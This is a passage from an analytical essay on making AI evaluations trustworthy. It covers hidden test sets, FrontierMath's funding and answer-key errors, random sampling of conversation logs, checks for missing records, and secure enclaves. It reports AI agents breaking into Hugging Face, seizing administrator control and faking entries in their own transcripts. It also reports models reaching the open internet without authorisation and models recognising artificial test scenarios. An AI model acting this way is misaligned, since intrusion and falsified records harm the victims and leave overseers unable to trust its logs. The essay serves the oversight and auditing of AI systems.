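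| The SAT, the American college admissions test | Yes, while the questions are in use | Very open, with published specifications and validity studies |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Yes | Limited, with broad task categories but few specifics |

Truong and colleagues want hidden content and an open design, and the SAT comes closest to that combination. Part of their case comes from economic models in which one party sets a test and another decides how to prepare for it. In one such model, Braverman and Garg found that if the effort spent gaming a classifier counts against its accuracy, the most efficient classifier needs some randomness. A hidden, changing test set has a similar effect. A developer that can't predict which prompts will count has more reason to improve the model's general behaviour.

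That argument depends on hiding the whole bank as well as the draw. A developer who has all 1,000 prompts can train on them all, so it makes no difference which 200 the evaluator picks. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that openness works better in some of the models, depending on whether developers respond to a known test by gaming it or by making real improvements.

Advocates of full openness object that hiding any part of a test weakens outside oversight, favours whoever has privileged access and can conceal bias. They would publish everything and constantly add new cases to deal with contamination. I find the worry about access and oversight hard to dismiss because both problems occurred with FrontierMath.

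### FrontierMath: who owned the problems and who could see them

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. Epoch AI made the terms of OpenAI's involvement clear only later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions to all but a *holdout set* of 50, for which it would receive only the statements.

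Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, and it also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission to reveal the involvement before the November launch, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see them.

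Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these arrangements. Epoch concedes that the contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but the agreement was verbal, according to a comment from Epoch in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The holdout set was meant to provide a check that didn't depend on trust, but it wasn't ready when o3 set its record. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Readers therefore had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained on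 the problems, though none of this is evidence that it had.

Even a finished holdout set of this kind offers limited protection. A model can't memorise solutions that its developer doesn't have, but a developer that has the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them or train on similar problems. Comparing scores on the two groups would reveal only a large effect. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, its scores on the 250 and the 50 would have to differ by more than about 13 percentage points for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance.

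Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its benchmark page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Readers are much better informed as a result, but OpenAI keeps its advantage as the only developer whose researchers can study the kinds of reasoning these problems require.

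### Errors that outsiders cannot find

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The 350 included a later set of 50 especially difficult problems.

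Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors, because only 12 of the 350 problems were public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI was the outside organisation best placed to check the rest, but its models were among those being scored. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so the old scores probably understated what the best models could do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, but some of that increase may consist of correct answers that the old key rejected.

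Epoch deserves credit for finding the errors and publishing the count. Public benchmarks have errors too, and OpenAI advises evaluators to treat broken problems as a standard risk. With a public benchmark, though, anyone who doubts an answer can work through the problem and say so.

An evaluator who corrects a faulty answer key should keep the old version, because it can help detect leaks. If a model gives the old key's wrong answer far more often than other models do, it may have been exposed to that key.

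One remedy is to release a sample. If 42% of the problems are faulty, the chance that 12 picked at random are all sound is about one in 700, so even a small release can reveal widespread faults if mathematicians check it. The sample has to be random, because an owner who chooses which problems to release will tend to choose the ones it is proudest of. A committed draw would prevent that. AILuminate's practice set serves the same purpose on a larger scale, since faults in the practice prompts are a good guide to faults in the official ones.

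The other remedy is a second review under a confidentiality agreement. The owner could give 50 randomly drawn problems to mathematicians with no ties to the owner or the developer, who would solve them without seeing the answer key. With 42% of the problems faulty, they would find about 21 bad ones, enough to place the true error rate between 29% and 55%. They could then publish the number and type of errors without revealing any of the problems.

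For problems this hard, such a review could take months of expert time. The original contract also needs to provide for it. Under the terms Epoch described, Epoch would need OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to a reviewer, so OpenAI could block the review.

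## Drawing the cases after the outputs are fixed

A developer that knows which cases an evaluator will check can take special care over them. It could send those prompts to a stronger model or have staff review the answers, even if the draw was fair. Drawing the cases after the outputs are fixed prevents this because nobody knows in advance which cases will count. It also lets an evaluator examine conversations with real users.

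### From the full log to the scored cases

Suppose a developer runs an assistant that will have 10,000 conversations next month, and an evaluator wants to know how often it gives harmful advice.

1. Before the month starts, the two agree which conversations belong in the sampling frame (by product, model version and date), how many the evaluator will score, and what counts as a failure.
2. The assistant serves its users as usual, and the developer's system numbers and records each conversation.
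3. At the end of the month, the developer freezes the log. It hashes each conversation separately and publishes a commitment to the full list of hashes.
4. A public lottery held after that date supplies the seed, and the evaluator draws 149 conversation numbers.
5. The developer hands over those 149 conversations and the list of hashes. The evaluator checks the list against the commitment and each conversation against the list. The other 9,851 conversations stay private.
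6. The scorer judges the 149. If the developer can't produce one of them, it counts as a failure.

A developer that wants a good result now has to handle all 10,000 conversations well. If it edits one after the freeze, the hash won't match.

A developer that knows in advance which month's log will be sampled can still take special care throughout that month. The evaluator can counter this by also choosing the month at random, for example from the past year. A bigger limitation is that the log contains only what users happened to ask. If nobody asked for help with a weapon that month, a clean sample is no evidence of how the assistant would respond to such a request. To test that, the evaluator needs purpose-written cases.

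On the other hand, with cases drawn from ordinary use, there is no purpose-written test for the model to notice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised this problem with purpose-written cases as a main objection to Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected models to recognise artificial scenarios, so it considered good behaviour in them not very informative without further investigation.

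### How many cases to draw

If a share *p* of the conversations are failures, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* draws all miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 2%, 149 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| True failure rate | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding a failure |
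|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one failure, the evaluator needs a sample of roughly three divided by the failure rate. The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. At a 2% failure rate, the evaluator needs 149 draws from a log of ten million conversations and 138 from a log of 1,000. These figures hold only if the scorer recognises every failure. If the scorer misses half of them, the chance of finding one in 149 draws falls to 78%.

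Finding a failure is much easier than estimating how often failures happen. One failure is enough to refute a claim that the assistant never gives harmful advice. But if the scorer finds three failures in 149 cases, the estimate is 2% and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. Estimating a rate near 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 cases, roughly 20 times as many. If the scorer finds no failures in 149 cases, readers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

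Random draws are nearly useless for very rare failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that the scan found four security tests in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised internet access. If each incident had left a single transcript, an evaluator drawing at random would have to read about 250 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. A targeted search is the only practical method here, although searches miss things too. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July and didn't discover the fourth until August. An evaluator can search the whole log and then score a random sample of what the search passed over, to estimate roughly how much it missed.

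### Failures missing from the log

All these calculations apply only to the log the evaluator receives, which the developer usually supplies. Suppose the 10,000 conversations contain 400 failures, a rate of 4%, and the developer removes 300 of those failures before freezing the log. The remaining 9,700 conversations contain 100 failures, so the measured rate will be about 1%. The lottery will still be fair, and every hash will still match because a commitment can reveal only changes made after it.

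The developer in this example removed only 3% of the log but hid three-quarters of the failures. A log that is 97% complete can therefore be badly misleading if the missing part isn't typical. An evaluator who knows that 300 conversations are missing, but not what they contained, can conclude only that the true failure rate is between 1% and 4%.

Logs can also be incomplete by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking contractors' conversations. The setting also switched off logging, so nothing recorded the flagged conversations or sent them for review until April 2026. They remained only in the raw transcripts. An evaluator who sampled from the list of flagged conversations would have found none from these contractors.

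There are several ways to check whether a log is complete.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers, which the system assigns as each conversation starts | Gaps where someone deleted a record | Conversations that never received a number |
| Independent logging by a customer, cloud provider or evaluator | Conversations that appear in the outside log but not in the developer's | Traffic that doesn't pass through the outside logger |
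| Reconciliation with usage totals, such as billing records | 10,000 conversations billed but only 9,700 supplied | Harmful conversations that the developer replaced with harmless ones of similar length |
| Direct query access to the developer's database | Records that the developer left out of the file it prepared | Records that never reached the database |
| Planted conversations, which the evaluator holds as an ordinary user | Known failures that don't appear in the log | Omissions of a kind that the evaluator didn't plant |

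Planting failures takes little effort, and a few are enough to detect heavy filtering. If a developer drops three-quarters of all failures, the chance that five planted failures all remain is about one in 1,000. However, the evaluator must use accounts that the developer can't recognise and exclude the planted conversations from the failure rate.

Direct access is the most useful check but the hardest to obtain, because the database contains users' private conversations and the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team see sensitive material on the company's premises under a restrictive agreement, or having an AI system analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The second option raises the question of who controls that system.

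### How auditors and vehicle regulators do it

Financial auditors have the same problem, because a company can leave transactions out of its accounts. International Standard on Auditing 530, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection. Its guidance also calls for evidence that the population is complete.

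The American standard, AS 2315, explains how to look for omissions. It was issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Brundage and colleagues would like to copy for AI auditing. To find missing sales, an auditor has to start from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents, and check that each shipment appears in the accounts, because a sample of recorded sales can't include the missing ones. For an AI system, an evaluator could draw from billing records and look for the matching conversations.

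ISA 530 also requires auditors to treat an item as an error if they draw it but can't examine it, unless another procedure can settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that, in a staff survey on how its models were used, the company had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative. Under the auditors' rule, a missing answer would instead count as the least reassuring one. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

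Vehicle regulators worry more that a manufacturer might build a few unusually clean cars for the test. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for selective enforcement audits, the agency can order emissions tests on new engines or vehicles from the production line and specify how to select them. The manufacturer must build the selected ones by its normal process, with no extra quality control. The US road-safety regulator buys cars from dealers for its compliance tests, so it tests the same cars that customers buy.

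These regulators also have a better sampling frame than most AI evaluators. Public authorities register every car by its identification number, so a manufacturer can't easily hide the cars it has sold. No outside body keeps a comparable register of AI conversations.

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the company's diesel cars had software that detected test conditions and reduced emissions only then, so any production car the regulator picked would have passed. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, which is equivalent to sampling an AI system's ordinary use.

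### The records METR received from OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail which records the three investigators received and how they tested whether anything was missing.

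METR had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask for what it wanted. On its first visit, at the end of July, it received about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission, but these arrived late on the last day.

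Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack worked, but not what share of the agents took part. They may also leave out agents that helped in ways the search terms didn't cover.

METR could check the transcripts against the message board, as an auditor checks records against shipping documents. On its second visit, in early August, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI searched more closely and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages. The result suggested that the transcripts METR had been given covered roughly 30% of the activity.

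METR had asked for a broader set but offered to proceed without it if the report described the limitation. OpenAI accepted the offer at first because collecting the data would take substantial time. After repeating the test, OpenAI invited METR back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time the set contained every transcript that mentioned the board's location, from runs of the relevant test by either of two models between 7 and 13 July.

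METR now had about 1,300 transcripts and drew another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent in the set; one had no match. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, it estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

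"Well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true figure of about 94.5%. METR also did the tracing with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and it considers such agents often unreliable. Still, the difference between 30% and 90% is far too large for either problem to explain.

The broader set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. METR didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. It estimated that this had happened in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. Hashing a log can't correct entries that the system being evaluated has already falsified.

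The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and by the 19th the agents had administrator control of the machines that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board much, but couldn't rule it out. An earlier copy, stored where the agents couldn't reach it, would have settled the question.

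METR's figure of 90% applies only to one message board over one week. OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, and those dates excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier board. It relied on OpenAI's assurance that the missing period contained no critical steps. It also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

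OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could state at the top whether any important redactions were left unexplained in the text, and it reported that none were. METR also admitted that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when making some judgement calls in drafting, although it stood by its conclusions.

### Risk reports and repeat tests

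Outside reviews of developers' risk reports have relied more on material the developer prepared. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report and other materials. For the later review of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared the report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR doesn't mention drawing any cases from Anthropic's logs.

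Those questions did uncover gaps in coverage. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of that 4%, which substantially reduced METR's concern. METR also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly all of its use. If that 10% is a random sample, it is large enough to estimate how often common misbehaviour occurs, but it has a 90% chance of missing a single serious incident.

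Outside evaluators' access may be improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said it had more direct access and more editorial independence than in previous outside evaluations, and it tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. But a review still depends on somebody asking for one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), it had not done so.

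*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes making checks after the fact routine. Organisations would submit their own evaluations, and an independent evaluator would repeat 2% of them with the original settings, flagging any result that differed by more than the reported margin of error. The sample would cover every organisation at least once per cycle. The remaining places would go mainly to submissions with scores close to a safety limit, such as a 20% rate of unsafe actions.

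The number of repeats matters more than the percentage. If 2% of submissions are seriously wrong, 20 repeats drawn at random from 1,000 submissions have only a 33% chance of including one of them. A 95% chance requires 149 repeats, and a 2% sample would provide that many only with 7,450 submissions. Covering every organisation could also use up all the repeats, since a 2% sample of 500 submissions would provide only ten, enough for at most ten organisations.

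Concentrating repeats on scores near the limit is a sensible way to catch small errors that change a verdict, but it could also encourage bigger lies. A developer whose model takes unsafe actions 25% of the time would be less likely to face a repeat if it reported 5% than if it reported 19%. Choosing some repeats purely at random would reduce that incentive.

Rerunning a developer's own tests can't show that the cases were too easy or reveal evaluations that the developer ran but never submitted. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that repeating only a sample leaves some of the conflict of interest in self-evaluation, and they have not yet tested the framework in practice.

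## Keeping the cases hidden while the model is run

Even if an evaluator writes new prompts, selects them fairly and tells nobody about them, the model still has to receive them. A prompt sent through a developer's online interface is encrypted in transit, but the developer's servers decrypt it so that the model can process it. The developer then has the prompt in plain text and could train on it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators commonly test proprietary models this way, with little more than the developer's word that nobody is recording the prompts.

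Giving the evaluator a copy of the model would keep the prompts secret but expose the weights, which are often the developer's most valuable asset. Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict with sets. Each side has a private set *P* of things it wants to keep from the other, and a required set *R* of things it needs from the other. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator (*e*) needs something the model's developer (*m*) wants to keep private, so that *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ is not empty, or if the developer needs something the evaluator wants to keep private, so that *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ is not empty. If both are true, the problem is mutual.

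The weights belong in *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ whenever the evaluator wants to examine them. The prompts belong in *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ even though a developer seldom needs to read them. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator isn't misusing a model whose safeguards are off, and the easiest way to get it is to watch what the evaluator sends.

### How much a leak can change a score

Leaks of test material into training data seem to be common. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. How much a leak raises the score is harder to estimate, because outsiders rarely know what went into a model's training.

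Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into a large collection of web text. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and then asked each model to solve the same problems.

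Including up to ten copies of the test in the training text made almost no difference to the share of problems solved. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the maximum. By a rough calculation, 100 copies would make up only about 2% of the largest model's training text. The models hadn't learned any mathematics, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell to nearly zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

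*Cross-entropy loss*, a more sensitive measure, detected much smaller leaks. It measures how improbable a model finds the reference solutions, so lower is better. By fitting a curve to their results, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.594 for models trained on clean text, however much computing power they used. With 316 copies in the training data, the floor dropped to 0.0347. These floors correspond to giving each correct next token a probability of roughly 3% and 97%, respectively. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy got below the clean floor.

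In these experiments, a single stray copy had a detectable effect on the models but didn't help them solve problems. I don't find that very reassuring, because the largest model was tiny by current standards and bigger models gained more from the same number of copies. But further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and frontier developers train on enormous amounts of text. Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, and they caution that the thresholds may shift at larger scales.

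A developer's logs would also differ from the leak in this experiment, since they would contain the evaluator's prompts and the model's answers but not the answer key. The missing key makes a leaked mathematics test less useful to the developer, but it hardly matters for a safety test, because anyone with the harmful prompts knows that the model should usually refuse.

Evaluators can check for a leak afterwards, although by then they can no longer rely on the leaked prompts. One test compares results on exposed and unseen prompts, as AILuminate's reserve set allows, but it needs many of both. Suppose a model fails 8% of the unseen prompts but only 4% of the exposed ones. Chance could plausibly produce that gap with 200 prompts in each group, but would be very unlikely to with 1,000. Another test is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Raising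 it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models that had seen ten copies or fewer.

### Who has to trust whom

There are four main ways to run a hidden test on a proprietary model. Each one requires somebody to trust somebody else.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator must trust | What the developer must trust |
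|---|---|---|
| Contract with zero data retention | The developer's promise not to keep or use the prompts | The evaluator's promise to stay within the agreed use |
| Delivery of the system to the evaluator | That customers get the same version | The evaluator's ability to guard the system |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary, with the prompts | The intermediary, with the weights |
| Secure enclave | The hardware makers, the approved software and whoever verifies the hardware's report | The same |

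Under *zero data retention*, a developer promises not to store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. This option requires the least work because the evaluator can use the ordinary interface. Bucknall and colleagues report that some developers offer it to certain customers, but they found it unclear whether outside evaluators get it or whether anyone could verify that the developer keeps its promise. An honest developer can also be wrong about what its systems record, as Anthropic was when a setting meant for internal use switched off the logging of flagged conversations.

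The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, did not want to rely on such promises. They tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, accepting that it might leak through commercial interfaces, and kept their fully private set for other uses. This protects the private set but means the best-guarded puzzles are never used to test the models readers most want to know about.

NIST has long used the second arrangement for fingerprint and face recognition. Developers send it compiled software, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. For its MINEX fingerprint tests, NIST has federal employees run the software in a secure facility in Maryland, on NIST's own machines, with no internet connection. In another fingerprint test, developers have no access to the test data before, during or after the test, but NIST gives them similar public data to prepare with. In AFCEA's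 *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*, Patrick Grother, a NIST computer scientist, describes the same approach for face recognition, with the images "sort of hidden away".

A developer can gradually tune its system to a test it never sees by submitting many slightly different versions and keeping whichever scores best. NIST's face recognition programme therefore usually accepts only one submission from each developer every four months. An evaluator who hides prompts in some other way needs a similar limit, because the scores make this tuning possible even if the prompts never leak.

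In return, the developer has to trust NIST with its product. NIST promises in its participation agreement to treat submissions as proprietary business information and to protect them with at least reasonable care. That seems to satisfy face recognition vendors. Frontier AI developers have more to lose, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

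A trusted intermediary would receive the prompts from one side and the weights from the other, run the test, report the result and delete everything. Bucknall and colleagues observe that this needs no new technology, but that the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to agree that the intermediary was unbiased. The intermediary would also hold both sides' secrets, so a single break-in could expose them all. And if developers paid it, it would have the same incentive to please them as commissioned evaluators have.

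### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is meant to replace the intermediary with a computer that neither the evaluator nor the developer can look inside. Both check what software the computer is running, then send it their secrets. Trask and colleagues set out a procedure for this using PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software.

1. **Hardware keys.** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
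2. **Memory encryption.** One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Even someone who removed the memory chips would find only scrambled data.
3. **Attestation.** As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the full list of hashes. This signed report, called an *attestation*, states which software the enclave is running.
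4. **Verification.** Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also sends a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. **Mutual approval of code.** The developer submits the code that runs the model, and the evaluator submits the code that runs the test. Nothing runs until both have approved it. They can practise beforehand with a fake model and fake prompts.
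6. **Execution and release.** The weights and prompts travel into the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whichever party or parties the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

Verification works only if the parties know what the hashes should be. Trask and colleagues recommend *reproducible builds*, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. Without them, an evaluator can confirm that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. The enclave must also block the usual ways of accessing a running computer. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential computing that enclaves disable debugging tools, which would otherwise let an operator watch or alter the program.

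A developer might not want an evaluator to see how its model works, but the evaluator can't safely approve code it can't see, because that code might copy the prompts to another computer. Trask and colleagues solve this with an *allow-list* of permitted operations. Most of the code that runs a language model consists of simple mathematical operations from public libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and these operations can't send anything over a network. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code, and the enclave certifies that they use only operations on the list. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

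An allow-list doesn't control what the results contain. Hidden code could in principle disguise a prompt as part of the output, and even an ordinary answer often repeats much of the question. A developer that receives the model's answers may be able to reconstruct the test, so it is safest if only the evaluator receives them.

What the enclave releases also affects who scores the answers. If it releases only a total score, it reveals very little about the weights, but a program inside the enclave has to judge the answers, and the developer will have reviewed at least part of that program. If it releases the answers to the evaluator, people can score them without the developer's involvement.

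All of this still requires trust. The chip maker could mishandle its keys, and some of the chip's lowest-level software is closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for instance by measuring side effects such as the computation's timing. Trask and colleagues describe the remaining risk as collusion between the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer, and leave users to decide how likely that is.

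### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial involved no real secrets, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the Institute's confidential tests. The test ran in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU widely used for AI, in Microsoft's cloud. The two sides agreed on the code and approved it during a call. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

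Five rows of data can't show much about performance, and the outside researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. But the trial showed that two organisations could get through the approval process together, and which steps took the time. Some people on the call asked for something simpler, like the padlock browsers display for secure sites, instead of the technical detail they had to work through.

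The 2026 pilots used unpublished prompts and a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google DeepMind supplied. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit whose staff include Miles Brundage, lead author of the AI Assurance Levels proposal. AVERI's prompts came from the AILuminate reserve set, which no model had processed before. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

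The pilot ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, in a machine whose Intel processor encrypted its memory. Google's software loaded the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and the model's answers, and its staff scored the answers. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and AVERI could not see the weights.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute then evaluated the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues describe this second run in much less detail and don't say how many prompts the Institute used or who scored the answers.

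They also report no scores from either pilot, and neither do Isaac and colleagues in Google DeepMind's announcement or OpenMined in its own account. Readers therefore can't tell how often Gemini gave harmful answers, or compare the results with a run of similar prompts through Google's public interface to check whether the enclave changed the model's behaviour. The pilots are evidence that the method can work with a commercial model, but they add nothing to what the public knows about that model's safety.

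The pilots separated the roles quite well in some respects. AVERI's staff did the scoring, and Google couldn't see the cases. The criteria for a harmful answer came from MLCommons working groups that included AVERI's representatives, although Google employees had contributed to AILuminate's first full version. But Trask and colleagues don't say who picked the prompts from the reserve set, or how. If someone chose them by hand, even in good faith, the failure rate on those prompts might not represent the full set.

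### Google's part in the guarantees

Trask and colleagues are open about three ways in which the pilots fell short of their own procedure.

The first concerns the code. Gemini depends on some proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source equivalents would have taken too much engineering for the pilot. AVERI therefore could not inspect or allow-list all the code that handled its prompts. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. This was probably a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but it left a serious gap, because the purpose of the allow-list is to keep uninspected code from accessing the prompts.

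The operating system raised a similar problem. Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get the same file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't independently confirm that this version matched the source code.

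Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider has little reason to spy on its customers and would need the chip maker's help to do so. But Google had also developed the model, so it was the party AVERI most needed to hide its prompts from. A dishonest Google could in principle have vouched for software that wasn't running. There is no sign that anything like this happened, but the evaluators had to trust Google not to do it.

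The 2024 trial had more independent verification than the pilots, even though the pilots had real secrets to protect and the trial did not. Microsoft hosted the trial's enclave, and services from Microsoft and NVIDIA verified it, so neither the developer nor the evaluator had to vouch for the machine.

A later pilot could fix this by using another company's cloud or an outside verifier. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a prototype that runs on the same types of chip as the Gemini pilots but has separately verifiable roots of trust, so users can check its components independently. In a test with a small open model, its extra checks added less than 10% to the GPU's processing time for each request. The proprietary functions will be harder to deal with because Google would have to rewrite them, publish them or let a trusted reviewer inspect them.

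Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave matched the version Google's customers use. An evaluator could get some evidence by sending a few disposable prompts to both versions and comparing the answers. But the public product could behave differently even with identical weights, because it may have extra filters around the model.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger check in *Attestable Audits*. In their design, the enclave produces an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the prompts, and publishes it in a permanent public log. If the developer also serves its customers from an enclave, a customer can check that the model they are using has the same hash as the tested model. That would solve the swapped-version problem, but only for developers willing to run their whole service in an enclave.

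Trask and colleagues hope that enclaves will also help evaluate models that might try to tamper with the test. They speculate that if a model altered its own weights or software, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. That would take more than the usual form of attestation, which NVIDIA describes as typically a one-time check at start-up. Such a check wouldn't detect changes that a model made later in the run.

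### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Amazon's cloud and measured its cost. Their enclave technology couldn't use a GPU, so they ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three public tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then compared the prototype with three set-ups that had no enclave.

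| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

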